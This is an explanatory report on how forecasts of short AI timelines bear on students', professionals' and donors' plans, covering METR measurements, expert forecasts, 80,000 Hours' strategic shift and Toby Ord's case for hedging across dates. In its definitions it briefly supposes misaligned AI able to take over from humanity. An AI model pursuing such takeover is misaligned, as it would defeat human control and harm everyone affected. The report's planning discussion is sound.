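# Short AI timelines and personal plans: careers, skills, donations and the worry about making a difference

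## The decisions at stake and the forecasts behind them

"Short AI timelines" refers to the view that artificial intelligence may transform the world within a few years. People who hold this view, or give it a serious chance, have to decide how it should affect what they study, whether they switch jobs and what they do with their savings. Most of the writing on these choices comes from two overlapping communities, effective altruism and AI safety. Effective altruists try to work out how a person can do the most good with limited time and money, while people in AI safety do research and policy work to prevent harm from advanced AI. Labour economists, philosophers and psychologists have studied parts of the same problem, often without AI in mind.

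Three hypothetical people read the same forecast, an even chance of world-changing AI by the early 2030s. The student is 22 and has two offers, one for a five-year PhD and one for a job that starts in September. The professional is 41, runs a hospital's finance department and is thinking of moving to an organisation that works on AI risk. The donor has $200,000 in savings and can give it away this year, or invest it and give a larger sum later. Between them they face three decisions: what to learn, when and where to give, and how to regard their own small part in an outcome that will depend mostly on what governments, companies and thousands of other people do.

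Transformative AI is AI able to change civilisation. It might, for example, double the pace of scientific progress, or be capable of taking over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its goals conflicted with what people want). A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when such AI arrives, so someone who says "my timeline is 2030" is using one year to summarise a range of possible dates. Many forecasters watch for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, because such systems could build better successors, which could in turn build better ones. Very fast progress driven by this loop is called an intelligence explosion.

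The student's PhD would mostly build career capital: skills, credentials, contacts and savings that raise what a person can do later. The job might be direct work, aimed at affecting the problem now. The two also differ in payoff time, the number of years a plan takes to have most of its effect. That might be eight years for the PhD, including the research that follows it, and two for the job. The professional has to think about leverage, the expected effect of a given effort if transformative AI arrives at a given date. Leverage depends partly on neglectedness, or how little effort a problem receives, since an extra person usually adds more where few are working.

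A donor can compare gifts by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. A grant with one chance in ten of preventing 1,000 deaths has an expected value of 100 deaths prevented, twice that of a grant certain to prevent 50. Counterfactual impact is how much better things turn out than they would have without the gift, and it falls close to zero if another funder would have paid for the grant anyway. Some donors would still choose the grant certain to prevent 50 deaths, because they want to be sure that they themselves did some good. Philosophers call this difference-making risk aversion.

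### How to read a timeline

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord illustrated this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode, or most likely year, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AI would reach this level by then. The median, the date with half the probability on either side, was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

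These figures are far apart because the distribution is skewed. The milestone can't arrive before today but could arrive decades from now, so the distribution has a long right tail. *Why AGI could be here soon*, a primer from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a reason for the peak to come early. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Developers have been increasing the computing power used in training about fourfold a year, and sustaining that pace takes a growing share of the economy and a growing research workforce. 80,000 Hours expected bottlenecks around 2028 to 2032. If growth slows after that, each later year brings less progress and should get less probability, but there are many later years. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the years after the peak held 73% of the total probability.

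Ord also divided Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. If the milestone has not come by January 2029, the 28% drops out, and dividing the other shares by 0.72 gives 49% for the term then starting, 18% for the one after and 33% for later. The median moves from 2030 to 2033, although Kokotajlo would have made no mistake and learned only that the milestone had not yet come. Ord worries that the public will see the change as a mistake, since most people treat a named year as the point at which they can start complaining.

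Ord's own forecast has the same shape but is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. The width reflects disagreement among well-informed people. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because "it could happen within a few years" and "it will more likely take ten or twenty" can both be true of one distribution. Both are true of Ord's, which is why he wants people to plan for the whole range.

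### What METR measured in 2026

Much of the newer evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software. The horizon grows a little over threefold in a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

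A model with a 27-hour horizon is still some way short of being able to work alone for 27 hours. It fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, and the tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when METR tested them on work that calls for judgement. They designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The estimates of how long tasks take people are also rough. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

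Company data suggest a lower level of ability on real work. In *Research acceleration*, a November report, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam takes such figures as proof that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do, and argues that the gap is widening. Naam is right about the level, since a success rate of about 50% on three-hour tasks is far short of the same rate on 27-hour tasks. Whether the trend is also wrong is less clear, because OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% in the same seven months.

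METR has also compared the costs of human and AI work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a summer test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers had been competing on for two years. Human effort cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The best agents were cheaper than humans only for budgets up to about $3,300, and some agents made no real progress. Stronger models have come out since.

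METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved forecasters more than any other measurement. After eleven weeks of work with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the gain to AI help with research, though human researchers stayed in control. In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal, but this is so far above the twofold gain in progress that it is a poor guide to the actual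 speedup.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

### What forecasters expect now

The main forecasts come from people with quite different vantage points. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, and Clark's figure reached a wider audience when Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, cited it in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Ord repeated the 2038 median in a July interview with Rob Wiblin. Kokotajlo now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, whose latest estimates, from 10 November, are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz responded to them in *Quickly, There's No Time*.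 On 25 November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to the news site Digg.

| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI": an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |
| Clark, cited May 2026 | Automated AI research | 60% by the end of 2028 |
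| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if no one deliberately slows AI down |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | The same | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI": better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
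| Ord, July 2026 | AI able to take over the world if it wanted to, with science and technology moving twice as fast | Median 2038 |

Legg measures AI against an ordinary person. A Superhuman AI Researcher would be far better than that at one job but might still lack many other skills. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is nearly the milestone Kokotajlo forecast in March, so the two forecasts can be compared. The probability rose from 27% by 2028 to between 35% and 65% before 2028 begins. Ord's milestone requires a change in the world as well as in AI, and Ord calls it the deadline for alignment, the date by which people must have made AI safe.

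So a 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 is compatible with a median of 2038 for transformative AI. But Lifland and colleagues do disagree with Ord. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to speed up everything after it, while Ord thinks that AI improving itself probably will not set off an intelligence explosion. He also thinks a brilliant new AI system might resemble a brilliant new graduate, who needs six months to 20 years of experience, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. Even so, he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

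It also matters that the AI Futures forecasts assume no slowdown. In the autumn Amodei called for all the leading companies to slow down voluntarily, and several supported the idea. Someone who accepts a 50% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 without a slowdown, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays it past that date, should plan on a 40% chance overall.

These forecasts change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change. The team then inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even its most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of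 a speed-up that large by November. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The team names METR's report as the biggest single reason, so a good part of the November shift rests on one study of one company, and most of that study's best evidence is hidden. The team also warned that it had published in haste and might have made modelling errors.

Recent history still favours taking the short forecasts seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders only a little faster. Todd had also expected slower progress. The comparison covers near-term AI capabilities, and a good record there is weaker evidence about when the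 world will change.

The student, the professional and the donor therefore need to ask which milestone their own choice depends on. A student worried about jobs may need to know when AI will outdo experts at most tasks, while Ord's deadline is more relevant to a donor who wants a grant to take effect in time. There are three broad views on how they should then plan. The first is that they should plan as if little time is left, and choose work and gifts that take effect soon. The second is that they should plan for both early and late dates, and keep some projects that need many years. The third is that they should change little about how they study, work, save and give.

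## The case for planning as if little time is left

If the student takes the PhD and transformative AI arrives in 2029, the training will be unfinished, and other people will have made the decisions about how to build and control the technology. If the student takes the job and transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2045, there is still time to go back for a PhD. People who plan for early dates think the first mistake is far worse than the second, so they act on the early dates even if they don't consider them the most likely.

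In *Timelines to what?* (June 2026), tlevin applied this reasoning to a two-year master's degree in public policy. Even assuming the degree would make someone 40% more effective in each later year, tlevin concluded that it wasn't worth missing 2027 and 2028. The conclusion depends on counting work before 2029 for three times as much as work in the eight years after. tlevin adapted that figure from a survey on a slightly different question and thought it could well be wrong.

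### What 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours adopted this outlook as an organisation. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also covered careers in global health, animal welfare and nuclear security. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well, while keeping its older material online. Staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years before. Few people were working on the risks, and there was still a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms took shape.

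On 4 April Niel Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, described how its work would change. About 80% of podcast episodes would be about AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years. The website would publish new articles only on topics relevant to AI safety, though that included subjects such as biosecurity where AI adds to the danger. The job board would still list posts in global health, climate and animal welfare, but staff would spend less time looking for them. One-to-one advising would change little, because advisers already prioritised people interested in the organisation's top problems.

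Payoff time had already influenced 80,000 Hours' decision to restart its headhunting service in 2023. It had paused the service, which sends lists of candidates to hiring managers, in January 2021, when early data suggested that it was less cost-effective than advising. By 2023 it knew more candidates and there were more jobs to fill, but 80,000 Hours (2025) also cited a higher chance of transformative AI coming soon, which made programmes with quicker effects more appealing. By September 2025 the team had run 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which its help had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches.

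80,000 Hours did not speed up all its work. It went ahead with a new edition of its career guide for a commercial publisher, begun in 2024 and released in bookshops in May 2026, because staff thought the text was nearly ready and would reach more people. Its headhunters had used AI to cut the staff time for a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. But in late 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, they shifted back towards searches run by people with AI's help, because a few excellent searches for the best organisations seemed more valuable than many good ones.

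The current version of 80,000 Hours' announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, suggests that people weighing a similar change ask whether their actions match their own best-guess timeline. It also suggests they ask, whatever cause they work on, whether to choose plans that produce results sooner or prepare for what transformative AI would do to their field. Someone working on malaria, for example, might favour a programme that hands out bed nets this year over one that trains scientists for the 2040s. 80,000 Hours also said that not everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

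### Todd's three scenarios

Todd gave more personal advice in the May 2026 interview with Qureshi, based on three scenarios. In the first, staff at the leading AI companies are right, and an automated AI researcher exists within a couple of years, with AGI following around 2028 to 2030. In the second, the same process runs into bottlenecks, computing power grows more slowly, and the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s. In the third, the current approach to AI stops delivering and further scaling becomes too expensive, so progress could plateau for several decades.

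People gain more from building career capital and trying different kinds of work when they have more time. The plateau leaves room for an ordinary career with long training, while AGI by 2029 leaves almost none. Some people argue that everyone should plan for AGI by 2029 anyway, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's help would matter most. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, people who planned for it can find something else to do in the early 2030s.

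Todd contrasted this with the position of a student who might not have graduated by 2029. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he thought that someone who had spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or even 100 times as able to help as a new graduate. The student may therefore do better to bet on the early 2030s and accept the risk of being too late. The senior official has less to gain from further preparation and can concentrate on the early dates. Todd's multiples are guesses, and they describe a person who reached an influential post. Many people who enter government never do, so the average graduate should expect a smaller gain.

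Combining the two positions, Todd advised most people to plan for dates a little later than the shortest scenario. A person's ability to help rises over time while the leverage and neglectedness of AI work fall, and he put the best year for impact at the point where the two lines cross. Taken literally, this is the wrong test, because ability and leverage have different units and the lines could cross anywhere. Impact depends on the product of ability and leverage, which rises as long as ability grows by a larger factor each year than leverage shrinks.

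Todd's figures show how much this can differ between people. A tenfold gain over ten years is about 26% a year, so waiting is better for the graduate unless leverage falls by more than about 21% a year. With a hundredfold gain, it would have to fall by more than 37% a year. The hospital finance director, at 41, might be getting only 5% better each year, so a 5% annual fall in leverage is enough to make moving now the better choice. Both also need to weight their estimates by the chance that transformative AI arrives in the year they are preparing for.

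Todd wanted more urgency than he would have advised ten years ago, though he warned against treating the choice as "three years or nothing". He thinks many people can move into AI work within months. He spent years building the effective altruism community, but as timelines shortened he moved to working on AI directly, because community building has a less direct effect.

### Four reasons to favour early dates

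In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney gives four reasons why a person might do more good by acting on short timelines, apart from how likely those timelines are.

One reason is neglectedness. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the people who influence it will mostly be those already in the field, whereas a 2045 arrival would give governments, foundations and thousands of recruits time to get involved. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor accept this point in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), but think its strength depends on what a person can contribute. If AI comes early, skilled people will be scarce and there will be more money than anyone can spend well before it arrives, so the argument is stronger for an experienced researcher than for a donor. Neglect can also end quickly. Delaney wrote that the world was not taking a near-term intelligence explosion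 very seriously, but that became less true in the autumn, when several leading AI companies backed the idea of a voluntary slowdown.

Delaney also argues that the near future is easier to predict. If transformative AI arrives by 2027 or 2028, it will very likely come from one of today's leading American companies, using methods that researchers can already study. MacAskill and Taylor think that by 2045 China and the United States would be about equally likely to be ahead. Forecasters have been badly wrong about the speed of AI progress even over a year or two, but this argument depends only on predicting who will build the technology and how. It counts most heavily against research on AI systems that nobody can yet describe. It is a weaker objection to general training, and tlevin makes an exception for the master's degree because it would still be useful if nothing dramatic happened before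 2029.

The third reason, which Delaney calls firefighting, is that most of the total risk may come from AI arriving early. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out fine may still think it would go badly if it came unusually early, before anyone was ready. The argument reverses for a pessimist, who expects catastrophe by default and sees a real chance of success only if there is a long time to prepare. The table illustrates both cases with invented figures.

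| Arrival | Probability | Optimist: risk of catastrophe | Optimist: share of all risk | Pessimist: risk of catastrophe | Pessimist: share of all good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 20% | 70% | 95% | 6% |
| Middle | 40% | 5% | 23% | 80% | 33% |
| Late | 30% | 2% | 7% | 50% | 61% |

The optimist should concentrate on early arrival, where most of the avoidable disasters are. The pessimist may do better to work on late arrival, because effort usually changes the odds most when they are close to even. Delaney lists this among the reasons for acting on longer timelines. The optimist's argument also depends on early arrival being more dangerous than late arrival. MacAskill and Taylor think it probably is, because progress would be faster and institutions would have less warning. But they also point out that current AI systems gain a good understanding of human values by learning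 from human writing, which might make them safer than the systems that replace them.

Delaney's last reason is option value, the benefit of keeping choices open. Someone who plans for 2029 can make a longer plan in 2030 if nothing happens, but someone halfway through a long plan in 2029 can't get the time back if something does. Direct work also builds career capital. Todd recalled that people who followed 80,000 Hours' early advice, around 2016, to work on AI are now often senior in the nonprofits, research teams and governments dealing with it. But it isn't always possible to return to a longer plan. tlevin is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree and will probably not go back. The student may find in 2031 that the PhD offer is gone, or that living on a student's income is impractical after earning a salary and starting a family.

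Delaney also gives reasons to plan for later dates. Many people in the field are young and will be more influential later, and anyone who thinks the Trump administration won't listen to arguments for AI safety rules may prefer to plan for the years after it. He judges the case for early dates a bit stronger and suggests acting on "30th percentile timelines", which means planning for the date by which one sees a 30% chance of arrival. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, that date was early 2029, about a year before the median, so the adjustment is fairly small. Delaney would vary it by person, with staff at leading AI companies planning for very early dates and high-school pupils for later ones, even if they all believe the same forecast.

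### Which work can wait

Another argument is that people should first do the work that matters only if AI comes early, because they won't have a later chance to do it. Work that matters only if AI comes late can wait until it is clear that AI is late. Unlike arguments based on forecasts, this one doesn't require early arrival to be likely. Someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance can still prepare for it first, provided that the other work loses little by waiting.

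For some technical work, waiting may be an advantage. *you should delay engineering heavy research* makes a comparison with space travel, where a probe launched in 2040 could reach the nearest stars before one launched in 2025 because its engines would be so much better. Similarly, a long training run for a language model begun in 2022 would not have produced a better model than a much shorter one begun in 2024. If AI tools keep making research faster, a large engineering project begun today may finish no sooner than one begun two years from now. The essay recommends avoiding big projects unless there is a clear reason to do them now.

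The ordering argument fails for work that takes a long time no matter how good the tools are. If the student's PhD plan needs eight years to have most of its effect, starting in 2027 would achieve that by about 2035. Starting in 2031, after four years of watching whether AI arrives early, would achieve it by about 2039. If transformative AI comes in 2037, only the 2027 start is early enough. Delaying a plan does no harm only if it would still finish before AI arrives, and by the time people are confident that AI is late, too few years may remain.

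Several kinds of long-term work cannot be hurried at the end. Delaney gives the example of building a community, which grows through its own members, so a late start loses the years of greatest growth. Some international agreements may also require many steps in sequence. MacAskill and Taylor add support for politicians in state or junior national offices, who need years to reach more powerful ones, and the development of an AI safety field in China. Outreach to school and university students is also slow, since a 17-year-old needs a decade or more to become a senior official. Most of this work would be of little use if AI came in 2027, so people who do it are relying on a later date.

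Ordering is therefore a good reason to postpone a large software project or speculative research on distant AI systems. It is a much weaker reason for the student to turn down the PhD, because training takes years whenever it starts and is worth more the longer there is to use it. The choice also depends on what the job would achieve. If the student would spend the first two years learning the basics, the job is partly training too.

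### Objections to the shift

When 80,000 Hours announced its change of strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum, many commenters objected on behalf of people who did not share its timelines. One, Rockwell, wanted the organisation to launch its AI work under a separate name and keep the original service, whose reputation had taken thirteen years to build. Rockwell added that if transformative AI was five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics needed to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. Cody Fenwick replied for 80,000 Hours that it had considered a separate website and might still create one, but the existing site didn't convey how urgent staff thought the problem was, and fixing that would need the same staff as building a new one. Fenwick agreed about nuclear weapons and pandemics, and said the new strategy included that work where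 it would help AI go better.

Other objections concerned the change's effect on effective altruism. Zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time, argued that the best cause was too uncertain for a central organisation to back only one, and cited survey results in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have joined a movement that left out their top cause. Organisers of university groups said they would stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for general careers advice. Nick Laing found the announcement tone-deaf and thought it should have acknowledged these drawbacks. Bowerman apologised for the hurt and said that 80,000 Hours' purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to recruit people to effective altruism.

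Jakob Lohmar objected that there should be one organisation giving careers advice across all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the best placed to be it. Another commenter, Jason, replied that the same reasoning applied to AI. There should be one organisation giving excellent advice on AI careers right now, and perhaps only 80,000 Hours could do it quickly enough. The dispute then depends on which gap other organisations could fill faster. If time is short, Jason's argument is stronger, because a new general service could grow over several years while a new AI service might come too late. Readers who doubt the short timeline don't have this reason to prefer his argument.

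Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI progress levelled off. Arden Koehler, who led its web programme, replied that its reputation might suffer, but that slower AI would probably be better for the world and she would still be glad the organisation had stated its uncertain views when it held them. In a separate exchange, a critic wrote that the new focus in effect declared the search for the best cause finished. Koehler answered that people and organisations have always needed to aim at some intermediate goal in order to do good.

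The most practical suggestion came on 30 March 2025 from a commenter called untanglerfish, who wanted 80,000 Hours to name a level of AI investment, or a benchmark that models should pass by 2030, and commit to returning to a broader focus if AI fell short of it. That would reassure people working on other causes that the emergency had an end. 80,000 Hours had already said that it would identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, while setting a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course. The thread contains no staff reply to the proposal or to another commenter's question about whether 80,000 Hours would publish those signs.

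During 2025 many experts moved their timelines later. Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" in its announcement with "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI more likely between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but it kept its strategy. By the time *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) described the swing towards later dates, forecasters were already moving back towards earlier ones. A trigger tied to expert forecasts could therefore have sent 80,000 Hours out of AI and back again within about a year. Investment and benchmark results, which untanglerfish proposed, are steadier measures, and AI has sped up since then.

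A commitment made in advance would also protect the ability to change course later, which is part of the case for planning around early dates. calebp, who supported the change, expected the clearer focus to help 80,000 Hours hire people who know and care a great deal about AI. By 2030 those people would make up much of its staff, and some of its former audience would have gone elsewhere for advice, so returning to a broad focus would be harder than it looked in 2025.

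## The case for planning across a wide range of dates

Someone who replanned their career after each swing in the forecasts since early 2025 would have changed direction twice. In the essay Forethought published in March, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and that people should plan for the whole range of credible dates rather than treat the question as a contest between short and long timelines.

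Well-informed people from different fields have disagreed for years about when AI will arrive. An economist who has studied earlier waves of automation and a machine-learning researcher each have relevant knowledge that the other lacks. Ord reasons that when two experts disagree, each has the better picture about half the time. Someone nearly sure that AI will arrive between 2027 and 2030 has to believe that almost everyone with a different view is wrong, although no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

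Most forecasters also say they are very uncertain about their own dates. In Epoch AI's 2023 review of leading forecasts, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. More recently, Ord said in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, that even Kokotajlo had an 80% interval running from nine months to 14 years.

Wiblin was nervous about relying on these intervals because the AI Futures team has modelled fast progress in detail but may have added the later years with much less thought. It is also unclear whether the later years reflect AI being hard to build or something like a war wrecking the economy. Ord replied that most people need to know when transformative AI will exist, whatever the cause of the delay, but too many forecasters estimate when it could exist if nobody held it back. He sees at least a 10% chance that a deliberate ban delays it until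 2040 or later. For someone developing a new approach to AI safety, years gained through a ban are as useful as years gained through technical difficulty.

Expert disagreement is a good reason to have a wide forecast, but it doesn't determine how much probability to put on the next five years, and long plans depend mostly on that probability. Ord puts it at about 20%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. Both are uncertain across decades, but they would still advise many people differently.

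Ord also warns against using uncertainty as an excuse. A minister who hears that experts disagree may feel free to assume whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares this with a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In the interview's version of the analogy, some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. A sensible town would prepare an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later.

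Waiting for experts to agree is no better, because they probably won't agree until transformative AI is already arriving, when only rushed responses will be possible. This weakens the advice to put off long-term work until it is clear that AI will arrive late, because that may never become clear.

### Hedging and betting

Ord uses "hedging" to mean giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI comes soon. Betting means working as though early arrival were certain. If a community sees a 30% chance of arrival before 2030, putting 45% of its effort into work that pays off by then is hedging, while putting in 95% is betting. Betting would leave the community with almost nothing under way in the 70% of cases where AI comes later.

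Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge much more than they do. He told Wiblin that their neglect of early dates is a bigger mistake than any his own colleagues are making. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on short timelines rather than hedging. He bases this on seeing many more pleas for work on very short timelines than for work on long ones, though he concedes that the full mix of work is hard to know. Pleas are a poor guide to that mix, since people tend to ask for whatever they think is missing.

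One commenter on the essay thought the community was hedging badly against AI arriving early. Researchers, the commenter argued, put too much effort into solving alignment, which is less likely to succeed the sooner AI comes, and too little into delaying AI. The commenter had also seen almost no reports on how to solve, within a few years, the other problems AI will cause. If the commenter is right, many researchers are planning for AI to arrive late without having decided to.

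Ord would prefer that people specialise rather than each hedge, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Governments and the safety community should make sure that someone is working on each plausible period, while individuals choose the period that suits their abilities and opportunities. The student could therefore take an eight-year plan and the hospital finance director a two-year one, even though both have read the same forecast.

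### What a five-year project loses

Ord gives an example from his own work. After writing *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, he believed there wasn't enough time to write another. A book takes about five years to have a real effect. The author has to plan it, win a contract and write the manuscript, and the publisher then needs about a year to print it. Influencing enough readers to justify the effort takes another year or more. Ord now thinks he gave this objection too much weight. With a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, another book would have a 4 in 5 chance of coming out in time, so it would keep 80% of its expected value.

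The same calculation works for any project. If the probability that AI arrives first is p, a project worth V if finished in time has an expected value of V × (1 − p). A 50% chance of early arrival halves the book's expected value, and Wiblin remarked that even a 50% cut is small compared with the differences between the projects people are choosing from.

Ord also discounts later work because AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later. This favors direct work today over a book due in 2031, and he thinks it sometimes matters more than the risk of arriving too late. He doesn't give a figure, so the last column of the table assumes that work that takes effect now counts for twice as much as the same work in five years.

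| Chance that AI arrives first | Value the slow project keeps | How many times better it must be than a quick project | The same, if quick work counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 | 10 |

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after these adjustments. He reasons that a person's best option is quite often several times better than the second best. He forecasts a 20% chance that AI arrives before a five-year project pays off, and roughly 40% for a ten-year project. With the doubled bonus, a slow project therefore has to be about 2.5 to 3.4 times as good as a quick one to be the better choice, and his guess implies that about half of the best slow options are. He offers no data, and people who think AI has an even chance of arriving early should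 expect fewer of their slow options to remain the best.

The 80% figure is also a little too high, because it assumes the book has its whole effect in year five, when a successful book influences people for many years. If its effect were spread evenly from 2031 to 2038, Ord's median year, the average chance of AI coming first would be about 35%, and the book would keep about 65% of its value. But other slow projects lose less than the formula suggests. Someone rising through a government department can do useful things along the way, and a doctoral student can publish early.

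Ord made the estimate in March and repeated it in July, before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the AI Futures team's earlier dates both came out in November. Readers persuaded by them would use a lower row of the table.

### Projects that need many years

Ord's list of work that can pay off handsomely after some years includes:

- founding a research field, an organisation or a company
- building a movement
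- writing a book
- foundational research
- a PhD or a major career change
- climbing the ladder in government or another large institution
- training promising students in AI safety or governance.

Quicker options would beat most of these if only the next three years counted, but some of them compound over a longer period. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to effective charities. Five years after Ord first had the idea, dozens of people were working on it, and more than 10,000 have now joined. Ord also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago and having to ask what "AI governance" meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field Dafoe was trying to found, and many governments want their advice.

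Ord told 80,000 Hours that it is "not that uncommon" for a longer project to have ten times the impact of the short-term alternatives, which would easily make up for a 20% loss. But he chose his examples because they succeeded. Someone deciding whether to found an organisation has to estimate the average result, including organisations that fail or stay small, and that average may be far below ten times.

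In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor give a more ordinary growth rate of 10–25% a year, the historical rate for the effective altruism community. Over eight years, that growth multiplies a community by between 2.1 and 6. If there is a one in three chance that AI arrives before the eight years are up, roughly what Ord's forecast implies, the expected multiple falls to between 1.4 and 4. Halving that for neglectedness leaves between 0.7 and 2. So recruiting people now for work in 2034 is a good investment at the fast rate but a poor one at the slow rate. MacAskill and Taylor add that a movement can also fizzle out or drift from its original values.

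### How different the world might be

Late arrival would also change which plans make sense. If transformative AI came in 2028, the United States would probably have the same president, and the leading companies and main technologies would be much the same as now. Ord's essay for Forethought describes a very different situation for 2035. The presidential term would be the third from now, and today's leading AI companies might have failed after an investment bubble burst. Researchers might also be using different methods, since the transformer, the design behind current language models, is only about nine years old.

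International politics could change just as much. American limits on chip sales may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry of its own, which it would have had 13 years to do by then. China may have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. Double-digit unemployment could make AI a central election issue, and politicians who now see slower AI progress as a drawback might come to see it as a benefit. Ord also expects national or international projects to become more likely than private companies to lead AI development, because voters and security services would object once they believed a company could build something more powerful than humanity.

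He therefore thinks people should be more open to ideas that couldn't work today, less keen on plans that depend on the details of current politics, and less attentive to daily news about which company is ahead. He is particularly worried about people who compromise their principles to please the current government or the leading companies, since both may have lost their influence by the time it matters. People who work on AI risk could also lose influence if the public hears years of warnings and nothing transformative happens.

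The same uncertainty makes it harder to choose a long project. A new European AI laboratory would be pointless if AI arrived in two years, but Ord thinks it could be among the most important projects if AI took ten. A person can't know in 2026, though, whether Europe will want such a laboratory in 2035. Over a long period, it is safer to build skills, contacts and institutions that would be useful under many governments than to make a detailed plan for a single government.

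### Who gains most from a late date

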